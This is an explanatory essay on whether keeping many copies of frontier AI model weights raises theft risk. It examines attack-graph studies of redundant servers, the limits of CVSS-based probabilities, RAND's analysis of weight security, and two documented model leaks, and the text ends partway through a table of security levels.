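# Copies of frontier model weights as added attack surface: what attack graphs of redundant servers can and cannot show

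## Why model weights are copied, and what an attack graph is

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them over weeks or months, and afterwards they stay fixed while the model answers users. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, mostly keep their weights secret. But to serve the public, they must copy the weights onto a large number of processors in many datacentres, some of which belong to other companies.

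Security researchers use attack graphs to work out how an intruder might move through a network. A 2017 study used them to show that adding a redundant server can make a break-in more likely even while it keeps a service running. Whether copies of model weights behave like those servers is disputed, and the answer depends on what a thief gains from one copy and why so many copies exist.

### What a thief gets

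Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024) compared a thief who has the weights with a rival starting from nothing. The rival needs training data, algorithms and an enormous amount of computing. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs computing power to run the model, which RAND said costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but this is a weak barrier because an engineer can remember it, many employees have to know it, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves.

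The stolen model may also be less restricted than the one on sale. Anthropic sells Claude Fable to all customers, but sells Claude Mythos, which lacks Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to organisations it has approved. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, and AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, described the earlier Mythos 5 as Fable 5 without its safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. If that is still how the products differ, a thief who took the weights from a machine serving Fable would have Mythos.

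Nobody can undo such a theft, because the thief can easily duplicate the stolen files and nothing the developer does to its own copies affects them. According to RAND, leading models have already been stolen once or twice, depending on how one counts; the press reports it cited concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A stolen copy becomes outdated as the developer trains better models, but the thief can train it further, and any harm it makes possible can occur before the next release.

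### Where the copies arise

Copies accumulate before the model is finished. During training the developer saves stored copies of the weights to disk at intervals, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure loses hours of work instead of months. An early checkpoint is of little use to a thief, but the last few are close to the finished model. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes weights in training as short-lived and confined to a few tightly managed clusters. That is true of the weights in the processors' memory, but saved checkpoints last until somebody deletes them.

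When training ends, the final weights go into central storage, and backups of that storage add more copies. Research systems also load the weights from there so that staff can fine-tune the model, test it for dangerous abilities or compress it for cheaper serving. Developers publish very little about this stage, so outsiders can't easily estimate how many copies a company holds. RAND observed that most uses of weights do not require free read access to all of them, so the number could probably be lower.

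Models are then served from replicas. A replica is one full working copy of the weights, loaded on a group of accelerators (specialised chips, mostly GPUs, that run AI models) that answer requests together. When a replica starts up, the weights pass from storage through the host computer's ordinary memory into the accelerators' own fast memory, where they stay unchanged for as long as the service runs.

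A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can try to enter it or take data out of it. A running replica adds to this surface because it can be attacked in ways that a file in central storage cannot. Jain and colleagues list three ways someone could read the weights of a replica on rented hardware without breaking into the serving software: from another machine on the same infrastructure, from another customer's accelerator on the same high-speed fabric, or through physical access to the server. They cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a neural network exactly by monitoring the traffic between host and accelerator.

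Many replicas run in other companies' datacentres. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra through its own API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running other companies' models. OpenAI had an exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft until it revised the terms in 2026, and its GPT-5.5 became generally available on Bedrock a month later, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Anthropic's models are on all three big American clouds. *Claude Fable 5* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced that model on Google Cloud in June, AWS (2026) offered its successor, Fable 5.1, in September, and Microsoft (2026) added Fable 5.2 in November. Google, which makes Gemini 4, can serve it from its own cloud without a partner.

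Partner clouds differ in how they handle weights. On Bedrock, the model provider hands them over to Amazon. AWS's *Data protection* explains that each Region (a geographic cluster of datacentres) has one deployment account per model provider, which Amazon's staff own and operate. After a provider delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the provider's inference and training software into these accounts. The weights are presumably copied too, because the software could not answer requests without them. The provider has no access to the accounts or to Bedrock's logs, so it would depend on Amazon to notice an intruder.

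Microsoft's price list, on the other hand, marks Fable 5.2 as "Hosted on Anthropic", which suggests that requests made through Microsoft go to systems Anthropic runs. If so, the listing added a way to buy access without adding a copy of the weights, and counting cloud announcements would overstate the number of copies. It is better to count sites, meaning datacentres or cloud regions that each have their own operators, configuration and physical access.

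A few copies go to customers. In May 2025 OpenAI staff arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, as Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory installed the model on its Venado supercomputer, which now runs on a classified network. OpenAI confirms the deployment and says that researchers at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. A thief would find that copy very hard to reach, but it is on a network that OpenAI does not run.

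### How many replicas a fleet holds

No developer publishes how many replicas it runs, but simple arithmetic gives the order of magnitude. In the estimate below, every input except the number of chips in Venado is an assumption.

Open-weight developers have already released models with one trillion parameters (individual weights). At one byte per parameter, the weights of such a model take up 1,000 gigabytes, which is consistent with RAND's statement that frontier models reach terabytes. If each accelerator has 96 gigabytes of fast memory and 30 per cent of it must stay free for users' requests, about 67 gigabytes remain for weights, so one replica needs at least 15 accelerators. Engineers tend to group chips in powers of two, so this estimate uses 16.

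The example fleet is Venado, which has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each with an accelerator, and 920 chips without one (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). If the whole machine served only this model, it would hold 2,560 ÷ 16 = 160 replicas. A commercial fleet is far larger and uses newer chips, so the last two rows of the table assume 100,000 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each.

| Size of weights | Accelerators in the fleet | Memory per accelerator | Accelerators per replica | Replicas |
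|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 2,560 | 96 GB | 16 | 160 |
| 4,000 GB | 2,560 | 96 GB | 64 | 40 |
| 1,000 GB | 100,000 | 288 GB | 8 | 12,500 |
| 4,000 GB | 100,000 | 288 GB | 32 | 3,125 |

These figures are more likely too high than too low, because Venado is a shared scientific machine, commercial fleets run several models at once, and operators often spread a replica over more chips than it needs because that speeds up serving. Still, a widely used model probably has hundreds or thousands of replicas at far fewer sites. At Los Alamos, for example, even 160 replicas would be in one building, under one set of administrators. A single accelerator also holds only part of the model, a sixteenth of it in the first row, so a thief who reads one chip's memory would still need the contents of the other chips in the group, or a stored copy, to run the model.

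### Why developers make so many

One reason to copy weights is availability, meaning that the service keeps running when something breaks. If a datacentre loses power, replicas elsewhere can take over. Availability alone requires only a few copies, perhaps two or three, provided they do not fail together.

Most copies exist to meet user demand, because one replica can handle only so many requests at a time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Higher demand requires more replicas but doesn't determine where they should be. In principle, they could all be on one campus if it had enough electricity.

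Distance and legal location, by contrast, add sites more than replicas. Distance is the weaker reason, because a signal takes only about 80 milliseconds to travel from Oregon to London and back through optical fibre, which hardly matters when the answer takes several seconds to write. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* offers customers a choice between processing within the United States and processing anywhere in the world, and the second option ignores distance altogether.

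Law and procurement rules are harder to avoid. AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference* describes the geographic option as keeping all processing inside a specified set of Regions. *Amazon Bedrock*, guidance from the British environment department Defra, points staff to the London Region to meet UK data residency needs. American government customers have two isolated Regions of their own, called GovCloud. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced two OpenAI models in both Regions in August, and AWS (2026) brought Claude Fable 5.1 to GovCloud the following month. Data residency rules govern the customer's data, but if that data must stay in a country, the model that processes it must run there, which requires a copy of the weights in that country.

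The effects of reducing the number of copies therefore depend on which copies are removed. A developer that closes a small site might lose its government customers but very little capacity. Removing half the replicas at a large site would leave users waiting and, if the site still had one operator and one network, might not make theft much harder.

### Attack graphs and attack trees

An attack graph is a diagram of the sequences of steps an attacker could take to reach a target. *SoK* (Agiollo, Lazzeretti and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies that combine attack graphs with intrusion detection, classifies the graphs by whether they represent network states, individual vulnerabilities, machines or whole attack plans. Graphs of machines are best for studying copies of model weights, because a copy on another machine appears as another point in the diagram.

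In a simple example, a model fits on one serving machine. A gateway passes customers' requests from the internet to that machine, and an administrator manages the machine from a workstation that they also use to read email. The graph has arrows from the internet to the gateway and to the workstation, and an arrow from each of those to the serving machine. An attacker thus has two routes to the weights.

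An attack tree is a diagram of the combinations of weaknesses within one machine that achieve a single goal. Weaknesses are joined by OR where any one is enough and by AND where the attacker needs them all. Suppose an attacker who has reached the serving machine over the network can take control of it through a bug in the serving software, OR with a stolen password AND no second login check in place. If the assumed probabilities are 0.2 for the bug, 0.5 for the stolen password and 0.25 for the missing check, the AND branch has a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The attacker's overall chance of taking control is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.875) = 0.3.

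If the attacker compromises the gateway with probability 0.1 and the workstation with probability 0.2, the chance of compromising at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28. Using the earlier 0.3, the attack success probability, meaning the modelled chance that the attacker reaches the target, is 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084.

The two routes, with probabilities 0.03 and 0.06, are not independent, because both end by exploiting the same weakness in the serving machine, if it has one. Combining them as if they were independent gives 0.088, which is slightly too high. The error becomes serious with more routes. For fifty such gateways and no workstation, the right answer is about 0.30, but assuming independence gives 0.78. Any claim about how an extra machine changes the risk therefore depends on which steps the routes share.

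The other difficulty is size, because the number of attack paths grows combinatorially with the size of the network and the number of vulnerabilities, as Agiollo and colleagues note. If ten serving machines can all reach one another, there are 986,410 routes from the gateway to any particular one of them, even if the attacker never visits a machine twice. Most of those routes are pointless for stealing weights if each machine holds a full replica, because the attacker can stop at the first machine.

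### One copy stolen, one copy left

Extra copies of a model's weights make it harder to protect confidentiality, which means keeping the weights from people who should not have them, but easier to protect availability, which means keeping them accessible to the developer. In an attack tree for stealing the model, the copies are joined by OR, because any one of them is enough. In a tree for depriving the developer of the model, they are joined by AND, because the attacker must destroy every copy.

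Suppose there are three copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of theft and a 1 per cent chance of destruction in a given year, all independent of one another. The chance that a thief gets the model is 1 − 0.99³, or just under 3 per cent. The chance that the developer loses all three copies is 0.01³, or one in a million. Both results depend heavily on independence, which is doubtful for copies that run the same software under the same administrators.

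A single surviving copy of the weights could not serve hundreds of millions of users, but the developer could make new replicas from it as fast as hardware allowed. If the weights were stolen, the developer could not make them secret again. RAND's study covered the theft, copying or mimicry of weights but not the protection of availability, though it treated the need to keep a model online as a constraint on how far anyone can isolate the weights.

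## The view that every added server adds risk

The argument that redundancy reduces security comes from research on ordinary company networks. *Evaluating Security and Availability of Multiple Redundancy Designs when Applying Security Patches* (Ge, Kim and Kim, 2017) starts from the fact that some critical security patches force a server to restart, which makes it briefly unavailable. Companies therefore keep spare servers to cover the gap, but an attacker can try to break into the spares too.

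Ge and colleagues define a system's attack surface as the total number of vulnerabilities an attacker can reach. By that definition, any spare server with a reachable vulnerability enlarges the attack surface, even if it is identical to an existing server, but it doesn't necessarily make a break-in more likely. To find out whether it does, they modelled attacks and downtime separately and compared several arrangements of servers.

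### Eight paths to one database

Their example network has six servers: one DNS server, two web servers, two application servers and one database. The DNS server translates domain names into network addresses, and the application servers run the company's own programs. The attacker wants control of the database and starts on the internet, where they can reach the DNS server or either web server. The DNS server leads to the web servers, the web servers lead to the application servers, and those lead to the database.

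This gives the attacker three entry points and eight paths. An attacker who goes straight to a web server can choose either of two web servers and then either of two application servers, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 paths. Going through the DNS server first adds four more.

Ge and colleagues represented the network with a hierarchical attack representation model (HARM). Its upper layer is an attack graph of the machines, and its lower layer has an attack tree for each machine. This split keeps the model manageable because a newly discovered flaw in the web software changes only the web servers' trees.

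The weaknesses came from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of software flaws. The catalogue rates flaws under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for severity. CVSS gives each flaw an impact score, for how much damage it allows, and an exploitability score, for how easily an attacker can use it. Both scores run from 0 to 10 in the version the study used. Ge and colleagues left the impact score unchanged and divided the exploitability score by ten to get the probability that an attack succeeds.

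Each web server has five exploitable flaws. Any one of three of these flaws gives an attacker full control. The other two work only in combination. The attacker exploits the first over the network, with an impact of 2.9, and then the second from inside the machine, with an impact of 10.0, to take it over.

Probabilities combine as in the earlier attack tree for a serving machine. An AND node adds the impacts of its branches, and an OR node takes the largest. A web server's impact is therefore the larger of 10.0 and 2.9 + 10.0, which is 12.9. The same calculation gives 6.4 + 10.0 = 16.4 for an application server and 2.9 + 10.0 = 12.9 for the database. The DNS server has a single flaw with an impact of 10.0.

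The impact of a path is the sum of the impacts of the servers on it, and the network's impact is that of its worst path: 10.0 + 12.9 + 16.4 + 12.9 = 52.2. This number has no unit, and adding spare servers doesn't change it, because the worst path still passes through only one server of each type. It is also an odd measure of harm, because an attack that skips the DNS server has an impact of only 42.2, although the company loses the same database.

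### What the monthly patch changes

Patching every flaw would take too long, so the operator in the example patches once a month and fixes only critical flaws, meaning those with an overall CVSS score above 8.0. This removes the DNS server's only exploitable flaw, and the server drops out of the attack graph. The web and application servers keep two flaws each and the database keeps three. Ge and colleagues report these results for the six-server network:

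| Measure | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attack impact | 52.2 | 42.2 |
| Attack success probability | 1.0 | 0.265 |
| Exploitable vulnerabilities | 25 | 11 |
| Attack paths | 8 | 4 |
| Entry points | 3 | 2 |

The figure of 25 seems to be a mistake. The study lists one exploitable flaw for the DNS server and five for each of the other five servers, which makes 26. The figure of 11 is correct, because four servers have two flaws each and the database has three.

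Before the patch, the attacker is certain to succeed because every server has at least one flaw with an exploitability score of 10. After it, the attacker has to combine flaws, which succeeds with probability 1.0 × 0.39 = 0.39 on a web server or an application server. The database still has one flaw that can be exploited over the network, with probability 0.86, and two that can be exploited only from inside the machine, with probability 0.39 each. Its impact of 12.9 suggests that the attacker needs the network flaw and either of the others, so the attack on the database succeeds with probability 0.86 × (1 − 0.61²) = 0.54.

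A single path from the internet to the database then has a probability of 0.39 × 0.39 × 0.54 = 0.082. Four such paths remain, but they share servers. Counting each server once gives 0.21 for the whole network, and treating the paths as independent gives 0.29. The published figure of 0.265 lies between these results, and Ge and colleagues refer readers to earlier papers for the formula.

### What a spare buys

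The study measures the benefit of redundant servers by capacity-oriented availability, which is the expected share of servers running, counted as zero when a needed service is down. The six-server network scores 5/6 if one of its two web servers is restarting, and 4/6 if a web server and an application server are both restarting. It scores zero if its only database server is restarting, because the other five servers can't serve customers without it.

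To find the long-run average, Ge and colleagues used a stochastic reward net, a diagram in which tokens move at random intervals between states such as "running", "being patched" and "ready to restart". Software converts the diagram into equations and solves them for the fraction of time the system spends in each state. The analyst assigns each state a reward, here the share of servers running, and the average reward is the availability.

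Each server goes down for patching once every 720 hours on average. The DNS server is down for 40 minutes: 5 to patch its DNS software, 20 to patch Windows, 10 to restart the operating system and 5 to restart the service. A web server is down for 35 minutes, the database for 55 and an application server for 60. The six-server network therefore averages 0.99707 of its full capacity, a loss equivalent to about 2.1 hours of full capacity in a 30-day month. Three quarters of that loss comes from the DNS server and the database, which have no spares.

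This availability figure counts only downtime from patching. The study's model of a single server includes ordinary breakdowns, but the network-level calculation leaves them out. With the study's inputs, the DNS software fails every 336 hours on average and takes half an hour to recover, so it would be down for more than an hour a month because of its own failures, compared with 40 minutes for patching. The study therefore probably understates the benefit of a spare server.

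### Five ways to arrange the servers

The most relevant comparison for model weights starts from a smaller network with one server of each type. Ge and colleagues compared it with four alternatives, each with a second server of one type. They plotted most of the results without printing the values, so the table below gives values recalculated from the published inputs, with 0.54 as the database's probability. The lower success probability comes from counting each server once, and the higher one from treating each path as a separate chance.

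| Design, after the patch | Availability | Success probability | Exploitable vulnerabilities | Paths | Entry points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spare | 0.99561 | 0.082 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Spare DNS server | 0.99617 | 0.082 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Spare web server | 0.99610 | 0.132–0.158 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Spare application server | 0.99644 | 0.132–0.158 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Spare database | 0.99637 | 0.120–0.158 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

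Every spare server improves availability. The monthly gain ranges from the equivalent of 21 minutes of full capacity for a spare web server to 36 minutes for a spare application server, which takes longest to patch. Three of the four spares, all but the DNS server, also make a break-in more likely than in the design with no spare. Ge and colleagues write at one point that more redundancy "reduces ASP" (attack success probability), but this must be a mistake, because it contradicts the results they report in the same discussion.

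The spare DNS server leaves security unchanged because the patch has removed the only exploitable flaw that either DNS server had. This is the study's most practical finding, but it depends on the public catalogue being complete, since a second DNS server is still one more machine that might have an unpublished flaw.

Ge and colleagues then set limits of the kind an administrator might choose. If the limits are a success probability of at most 0.2 and availability of at least 0.9962, the spare application server and the spare database qualify, but the spare DNS server misses the availability limit by about a minute and a half of capacity a month. If the limits are 0.1 and 0.9961, only the spare DNS server qualifies.

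They also tried adding limits of nine exploitable vulnerabilities, two paths and one entry point to the looser pair of limits. The spare application server still qualifies, but the spare database does not, because it has ten vulnerabilities.

A spare database is the study's closest match to a second copy of model weights, because it is another place that holds what the attacker wants, while a spare web server is another way in. The spare database failed the stricter test only because the count included the same three database flaws twice. Whether they should count twice is open to dispute. Ge and colleagues assume that the effort needed to break into one server doesn't affect the effort needed for another. Duman, Zhang and colleagues, in *Measuring the Security Posture of IEC 61850 Substations with Redundancy*, count only distinct weaknesses, so two identical subsystems are no more secure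 than one.

The study also keeps the patch schedule fixed, so it cannot show one way that spares can improve security. In the network with no spare, patching cuts the success probability from 1.0 to 0.082, while adding a database raises it again to 0.158 at most. An operator with a spare can patch one machine while the other carries the load, so they have less reason to wait for a quiet night at the end of the month. If they closed the critical flaws even a little sooner as a result, the spare could make the network safer overall.

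### From six servers to four hundred

Six servers are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of replicas a frontier developer runs. In *Evaluating the Security and Economic Effects of Moving Target Defense Techniques*, Alavizadeh, Aref and colleagues (2020) applied HARM to a simulated cloud of 150 to 400 virtual machines, which are computers defined in software that can share physical hardware. The attacker enters from outside and moves through the virtual machines towards a single database.

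Alavizadeh and colleagues calculated the system's total risk, the cost of attacking it, and the attacker's return, which is the ratio of risk to cost. All three rose as the cloud grew. They describe the increase as linear, but it was steeper than proportional. The return on attack was between 300,000 and 350,000 with 200 machines and between 1 million and 1.5 million with 400, so doubling the machines multiplied the return by roughly three to five. Some of the machines had switched operating systems in these runs, so the figures may not exactly match those for the plain cloud.

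Much of the growth comes from how the measures are calculated. The risk of one virtual machine is the exploitability of its worst flaw multiplied by the impact. Alavizadeh and colleagues add up the risks along each path and then add up the totals for all the paths, so a machine on twenty paths counts twenty times. In a smaller example, a health-records cloud with ten virtual machines, the total risk is 211.7, compared with 14.75 if each machine is counted once.

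Attack cost has the same problem. It came to about 2.3 million in the 400-machine cloud, but no flaw in the study costs more than 4.5 to exploit, so exploiting one flaw on every machine would cost at most 1,800. An attacker needs only one path and incurs only that path's cost. Taken literally, the results would also mean that a larger cloud is both riskier and far more costly to attack. Both measures probably mainly reflect the number of paths.

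The simulated cloud also has a single target, and adding virtual machines creates more ways to reach it, whereas each replica in a fleet serving one model is itself a target. The cloud study is therefore better evidence about the risk from large, densely connected networks than about the risk from having more copies of a model.

Alavizadeh and colleagues warn that redundancy may raise system risk, but they tested it only in combination with two other defences: moving virtual machines around and varying their operating systems. Under a simulated ten-hour attack, the cloud with all three defences was still about 40 per cent reliable, compared with almost zero for the undefended cloud, and its security metrics also improved. These results don't show what effect redundancy had by itself.

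In *Towards Models for Availability and Security Evaluation of Cloud Computing*, Torquato and Vieira (2019) noted that an earlier HARM assessment by Alavizadeh and others left out, among other things, hardware failures, software failures, and attacks between virtual machines on the same physical host. These gaps also matter for rented hardware. Real fleets change from hour to hour as replicas start and stop with demand, and Agiollo and colleagues describe using attack graphs in networks that change in real time as an open research problem.

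### Whether a severity score can be a probability

Every probability in the 2017 study is a CVSS exploitability score divided by ten. Under version 2 of CVSS, which the study's numbers follow, analysts get that score by answering three questions about a flaw, not by observing attacks. They ask where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, and how many times the attacker has to log in. *CVSS v2.0 Equations*, published by the US standards institute NIST, gives each answer a fixed weight and multiplies the three weights together and then by 20.

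The study's 16 listed flaws have only three different probabilities, and the formula reproduces all of them:

| Where the attacker must be | Complexity | Calculation | Score | "Probability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the network | Low | 20 × 0.71 × 0.704 × 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Anywhere on the network | Medium | 20 × 0.61 × 0.704 × 1 | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| On the machine itself | Low | 20 × 0.71 × 0.704 × 0.395 | 3.9 | 0.39 |

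A probability of 1.0 means that an attacker can exploit the flaw remotely, easily and without logging in, not that every attempt succeeds. The formula leaves out who is attacking, how long they have and what defences they meet. *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* (Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, 2007), the official account of version 2, states that CVSS is not a threat rating system and describes the base score as constant over time and across users' environments. The chance of a break-in varies with both.

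The value of 0.39 is also flawed because it counts one obstacle twice. CVSS gives a lower score to a flaw that works only from inside a machine, because the attacker has to get onto the machine first. The attack tree already includes that step as the network flaw on the other side of the AND.

The results change a great deal if an attacker who is already on the machine can use the local flaw with probability 1.0. Every web and application server is then certain to be compromised, even after the patch, and the attacker's probability of success against the network with no spare rises from 0.082 to 0.86. If each server is counted once, a spare web or application server adds nothing to that figure, while a spare database raises it to 0.98. The spare database, which was the least harmful of the three spares that still had exploitable flaws on the published inputs, is now the only one that adds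 risk.

Some of the paths may not exist. In the CVSS formula, an impact of 2.9 means a partial loss of only one of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker who can run commands on a server can usually read, alter and disrupt at least part of what is on it, which would score 6.4. The flaws with an impact of 2.9 on the web servers and the database may therefore not give the attacker the foothold that the trees assume, and without that foothold the patched network has no path to the database. According to *Gotta Catch 'em All* (2023), a paper on combining CVSS scores, the main drawback of graph-based methods is that existing databases don't directly record which flaws an attacker can chain together.

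Researchers disagree about which score to convert to a probability, and how. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (Enoch, Hong, Ge, Dong Seong Kim and colleagues, 2020) divides the overall base score by ten, rather than the exploitability score. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) still does this, turning a base score of 8.8 into a probability of 0.88. Because the base score includes impact, a more damaging flaw gets a higher probability of success even if it is no easier to exploit. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which builds attack trees for systems based on language models, avoids this by using only exploitability inside the tree and accounting for impact only at the attacker's goal.

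The version of CVSS also matters. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) divides exploitability scores by 10 under version 2 but by 3.9 under version 3, and uses the result as the cost of an attack, not its probability. The values in the 2020 cloud study look like version 3 scores divided by 10. If so, dividing by 3.9 instead would raise the study's highest value from 0.28 to 0.72 and make the product of the probabilities along a five-machine path about 110 times larger.

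The scores are not very stable either. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports the criticism that nobody has justified the base-score formula empirically or theoretically. One of the user studies it reviews found that 38 per cent of evaluations put a flaw in a different severity class from the official database, and even security experts gave the same flaws a broad range of scores.

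Modellers know most of this. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) acknowledges that CVSS does not estimate the probability of exploitation and that the literature uses it "in the absence of better indicators". The lack of better indicators is a fair reason to use the scores to explore a model, but a weak reason to report a success probability to three decimal places.

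### How to count paths that overlap

Even with better inputs, an analyst would still have to decide how to combine paths that share servers. Enoch and colleagues set the network's success probability equal to that of the path most likely to succeed. Under this rule, adding an identical spare leaves the probability unchanged, because its path is exactly as likely to succeed as the original, and all five designs in the table above would score 0.082. The published 0.265 for the six-server network can't have come from this rule, since no single path through the patched network can exceed 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.152. *Automated Security Assessment for the Internet of Things* (2021) also rates a network by a single path, the one with the highest risk.

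Researchers who use the same modelling method have thus applied rules that give conflicting answers about whether redundancy reduces security. *Model-based Cybersecurity Analysis* (2021), a review by researchers who work with HARM, lists many measures they have calculated with it, including success probability, impact, risk and return on attack. HARM describes the network and its weaknesses, but the analyst has to choose how to turn that description into a number.

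The best-path rule underestimates the risk if an attacker who fails against one database can try another with a fresh chance of success. Treating every path as a separate chance overestimates it when paths share a server, as in the earlier example of fifty gateways. Counting each server once avoids both errors if the servers are compromised independently.

The difference is small with two databases, but it grows quickly as the operator adds more behind the same web server and application server. Counting each server once gives a success probability of 0.082 with one database and 0.120 with two, and the probability levels off at 0.152, the chance of getting past the web and application servers. Treating the paths as independent gives 0.58 for ten databases and more than 0.999 for a hundred.

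The number of copies of model weights therefore matters less than the view suggests if an attacker has to pass the same defences to reach any of them. A copy that an attacker can reach by a new route, through different administrators or a different company's network, can raise the risk well above that ceiling. The spare web server in the 2017 study has the same effect on a small scale, since it is the only spare that adds an entry point after the patch.

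### Ranking designs with doubtful numbers

Modellers can reply that choosing between designs doesn't require accurate probabilities. If CVSS scores are wrong in the same way for every design, the safest one still ranks as the safest. Ge and colleagues offer their method for this kind of choice, to help administrators decide where to put a spare server.

Part of their ranking holds up. If nothing else changes, adding a spare server can't make an attack harder, because the attacker can ignore it. A spare with no usable weakness doesn't make an attack easier either. Both statements are true whatever the probabilities are, and together they place the network with no spare and the one with a spare DNS server at the safe end of the ranking.

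The order of the remaining designs is less certain. A spare database may rank slightly above, level with, or below a spare web or application server, depending on how the analyst counts paths and scores local flaws. The administrator's limits also depend on the probabilities themselves, not just on their order. If the rule is to accept any design with an attack success probability below 0.2, every design in the comparison would fail once the local flaws were rescored.

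A developer considering another site for its weights has to compare a known gain in capacity with an added chance of theft. It would need to know whether the site raises that chance from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, or from one in ten to two in ten. Adding the site ranks as the riskier option in both cases, but the gain in capacity could justify the first increase and not the second.

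## The view that weights should be kept in few places

The case for keeping weights in few places rests mainly on copies that are less well protected than the original. RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights, and one is to find an additional copy that the security team guards less carefully than the main one or doesn't know about. The studies of redundant servers, by contrast, compare spares that are as well protected as the original.

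RAND treats a neglected copy as a separate path to the weights. An attacker who finds it doesn't have to get past the company's other security, however good that is, so spending more on the main copy doesn't make up for the gap.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of stealing the main copy in a given year and a 20 per cent chance of stealing a backup that nobody has looked at since training ended. The chance that the weights are stolen that year is 1 − (0.99 × 0.80) = 20.8 per cent. Making the main copy ten times safer reduces this only to 20.1 per cent, while deleting the backup reduces it to 1 per cent. The backup adds as much risk as about 22 more copies protected as well as the main one, even if each of those gave the thief a separate chance.

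### Backups, laptops and lost drives

Some less secure copies are deliberate, such as backups or the local copies that research teams work from. Others are accidental. RAND mentions checkpoints left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to keep only briefly.

Its examples come from outside AI. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs copied the personal data of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel onto a laptop, and a thief stole it. Uber kept backups of its user databases in a less secure environment than its live service, and attackers got into the backups. Several companies threw away hard drives without destroying the data on them. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. The stick held patrol details, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen.

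These cases show that large organisations lose track of sensitive copies, but most of the files were small. Frontier models are far larger, and RAND expects their size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice. Size doesn't fully protect them, though. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, equal in size to 38 copies of a 1,000-gigabyte model. The data included backups of employees' workstations. It was exposed through an access token that opened more storage than intended, which RAND classes as a configuration error.

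RAND also asked experts how likely different attackers would be to succeed with each method. The table compares the experts' scores for finding a less secure copy with their scores for exploiting a bug in the software that controls access.

| Attacker | Typical resources | Less secure copy | Bug in access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | 20–40% | Up to 20% |
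| Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 20–40% | Up to 20% |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million (an insider has less) | 40–60% | 20–40% |
| Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Over 80% | 40–60% |
| Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Over 80% | 60–80% |

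The neglected copy is the easier target for every type of attacker. The percentages are rough, because RAND interviewed 32 experts and most commented on only a minority of the attack methods. The percentages also describe an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain, so the percentages can't be used as probabilities of theft in an attack tree.

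Each score also includes the chance that the weakness exists. This matters because a developer can't easily rid its access software of bugs, but it can search its own network for stray copies and delete them.

### The two models that leaked

Two leaks of language model weights are well documented, and neither seems to have come from a machine serving customers. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA model and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. Meta was not running LLaMA as a public service, so it had no production servers to steal the weights from. They almost certainly came from one of the copies Meta had given to outsiders.

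The second leak came in January 2024, when a model of unknown origin appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that it was a compressed and watermarked version of an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. This copy, too, had gone to an outsider, and compression made it smaller and easier to pass on.

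The International AI Safety Report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is consistent with both leaks if theft requires a break-in, because the people who passed on the files probably had permission to hold them. It is also consistent with undisclosed thefts. A leak that ends in a public download is the easiest kind to detect, whereas a government that stole a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

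Two cases are very few, and both companies had handed out the weights more freely than a developer would hand out its best model today. Still, they support the claim that giving copies to people the developer doesn't control creates risk, which is narrower than the claim that fewer copies are safer. Neither case is evidence about what happens when a developer doubles the number of replicas in its own datacentre.

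### What each security level requires

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, and SL3 crime syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, and SL5 systems could plausibly stop most of those agencies' top-priority operations. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND presents the levels as benchmarks to help security teams, not as a standard companies must meet.

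| Level | Where copies may be | Control over new copies |
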